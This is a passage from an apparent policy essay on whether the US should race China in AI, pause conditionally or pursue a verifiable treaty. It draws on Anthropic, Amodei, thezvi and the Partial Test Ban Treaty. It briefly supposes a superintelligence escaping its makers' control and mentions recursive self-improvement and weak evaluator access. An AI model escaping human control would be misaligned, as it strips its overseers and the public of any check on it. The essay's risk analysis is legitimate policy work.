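The Chinese Communist Party guards its monopoly on power, so it has its own reason to fear an AI that nobody can control. It might therefore be willing to stop short of superintelligence while still competing hard on less capable AI. Nobody has publicly tested this, because the US government has not offered to slow down.

### Whether a democratic lead means democratic control

In earlier cases, when one democracy held back, another often benefited. For instance, most of the countries that gained from American limits on stem-cell research were democracies. The objection is stronger for AI because the closest rival is China. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. A government with that record could do great harm with much better AI, and its citizens could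 not vote it out.

Anyone who makes this argument still has to explain what a lead would achieve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all these. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly says that American policymakers feared China would gain "unspecified" advantages.

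If a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, having American makers would not make it democratic. Even if they kept control, the people in charge would at first be a company's unelected managers. An American government could regulate them, and voters and courts could check the government, which is a real advantage over China. But that advantage depends on passing and enforcing laws to regulate AI companies, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

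### Racing, conditional pauses and a treaty

Racing makes the most sense for someone who thinks developers will solve the safety problems as they go, that China would ignore American restraint, and that a lost lead is hard to recover. On those assumptions, a pause gives up medical and economic benefits and some security for very little in return. A larger lead might also make it easier to slow down later, when researchers understand the danger better. But each country can reason this way at every stage, so they may never slow down.

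A conditional pause starts only when there is a clear reason to stop. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, other developers then pause similar work, and all of them investigate before continuing. Under this scheme, no company loses ground to a rival, and the length of the pause depends on what investigators find. One obstacle is antitrust law, which competitors may break by agreeing to hold back products. Amodei wants government support partly for this reason.

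Such a pause also depends on evaluators who know what a company is doing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators, but reports that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, in part to protect intellectual property. He also wants Amodei to state plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to that pause, but he could still oppose it because he believes companies can build AI safely.

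A treaty is the only one of the three that could stop both countries from racing. It is the best choice if D is high and inspectors can catch most violations, and the United States would give up much less under it than in a pause of its own, because China would pause too. Critics such as Dossier reply that nobody could verify Chinese compliance. The New Indian Express makes this objection more precisely. Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement with the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

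The newspaper's comparison suggests a partial solution. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. An AI treaty could similarly start by covering large training runs and registered chips, as in the MIRI draft, and leave the rate of self-improvement for later. Governments could check compliance with those rules, but AI companies could still use their existing chips and models to automate research, which is the development that prompted the July letter.
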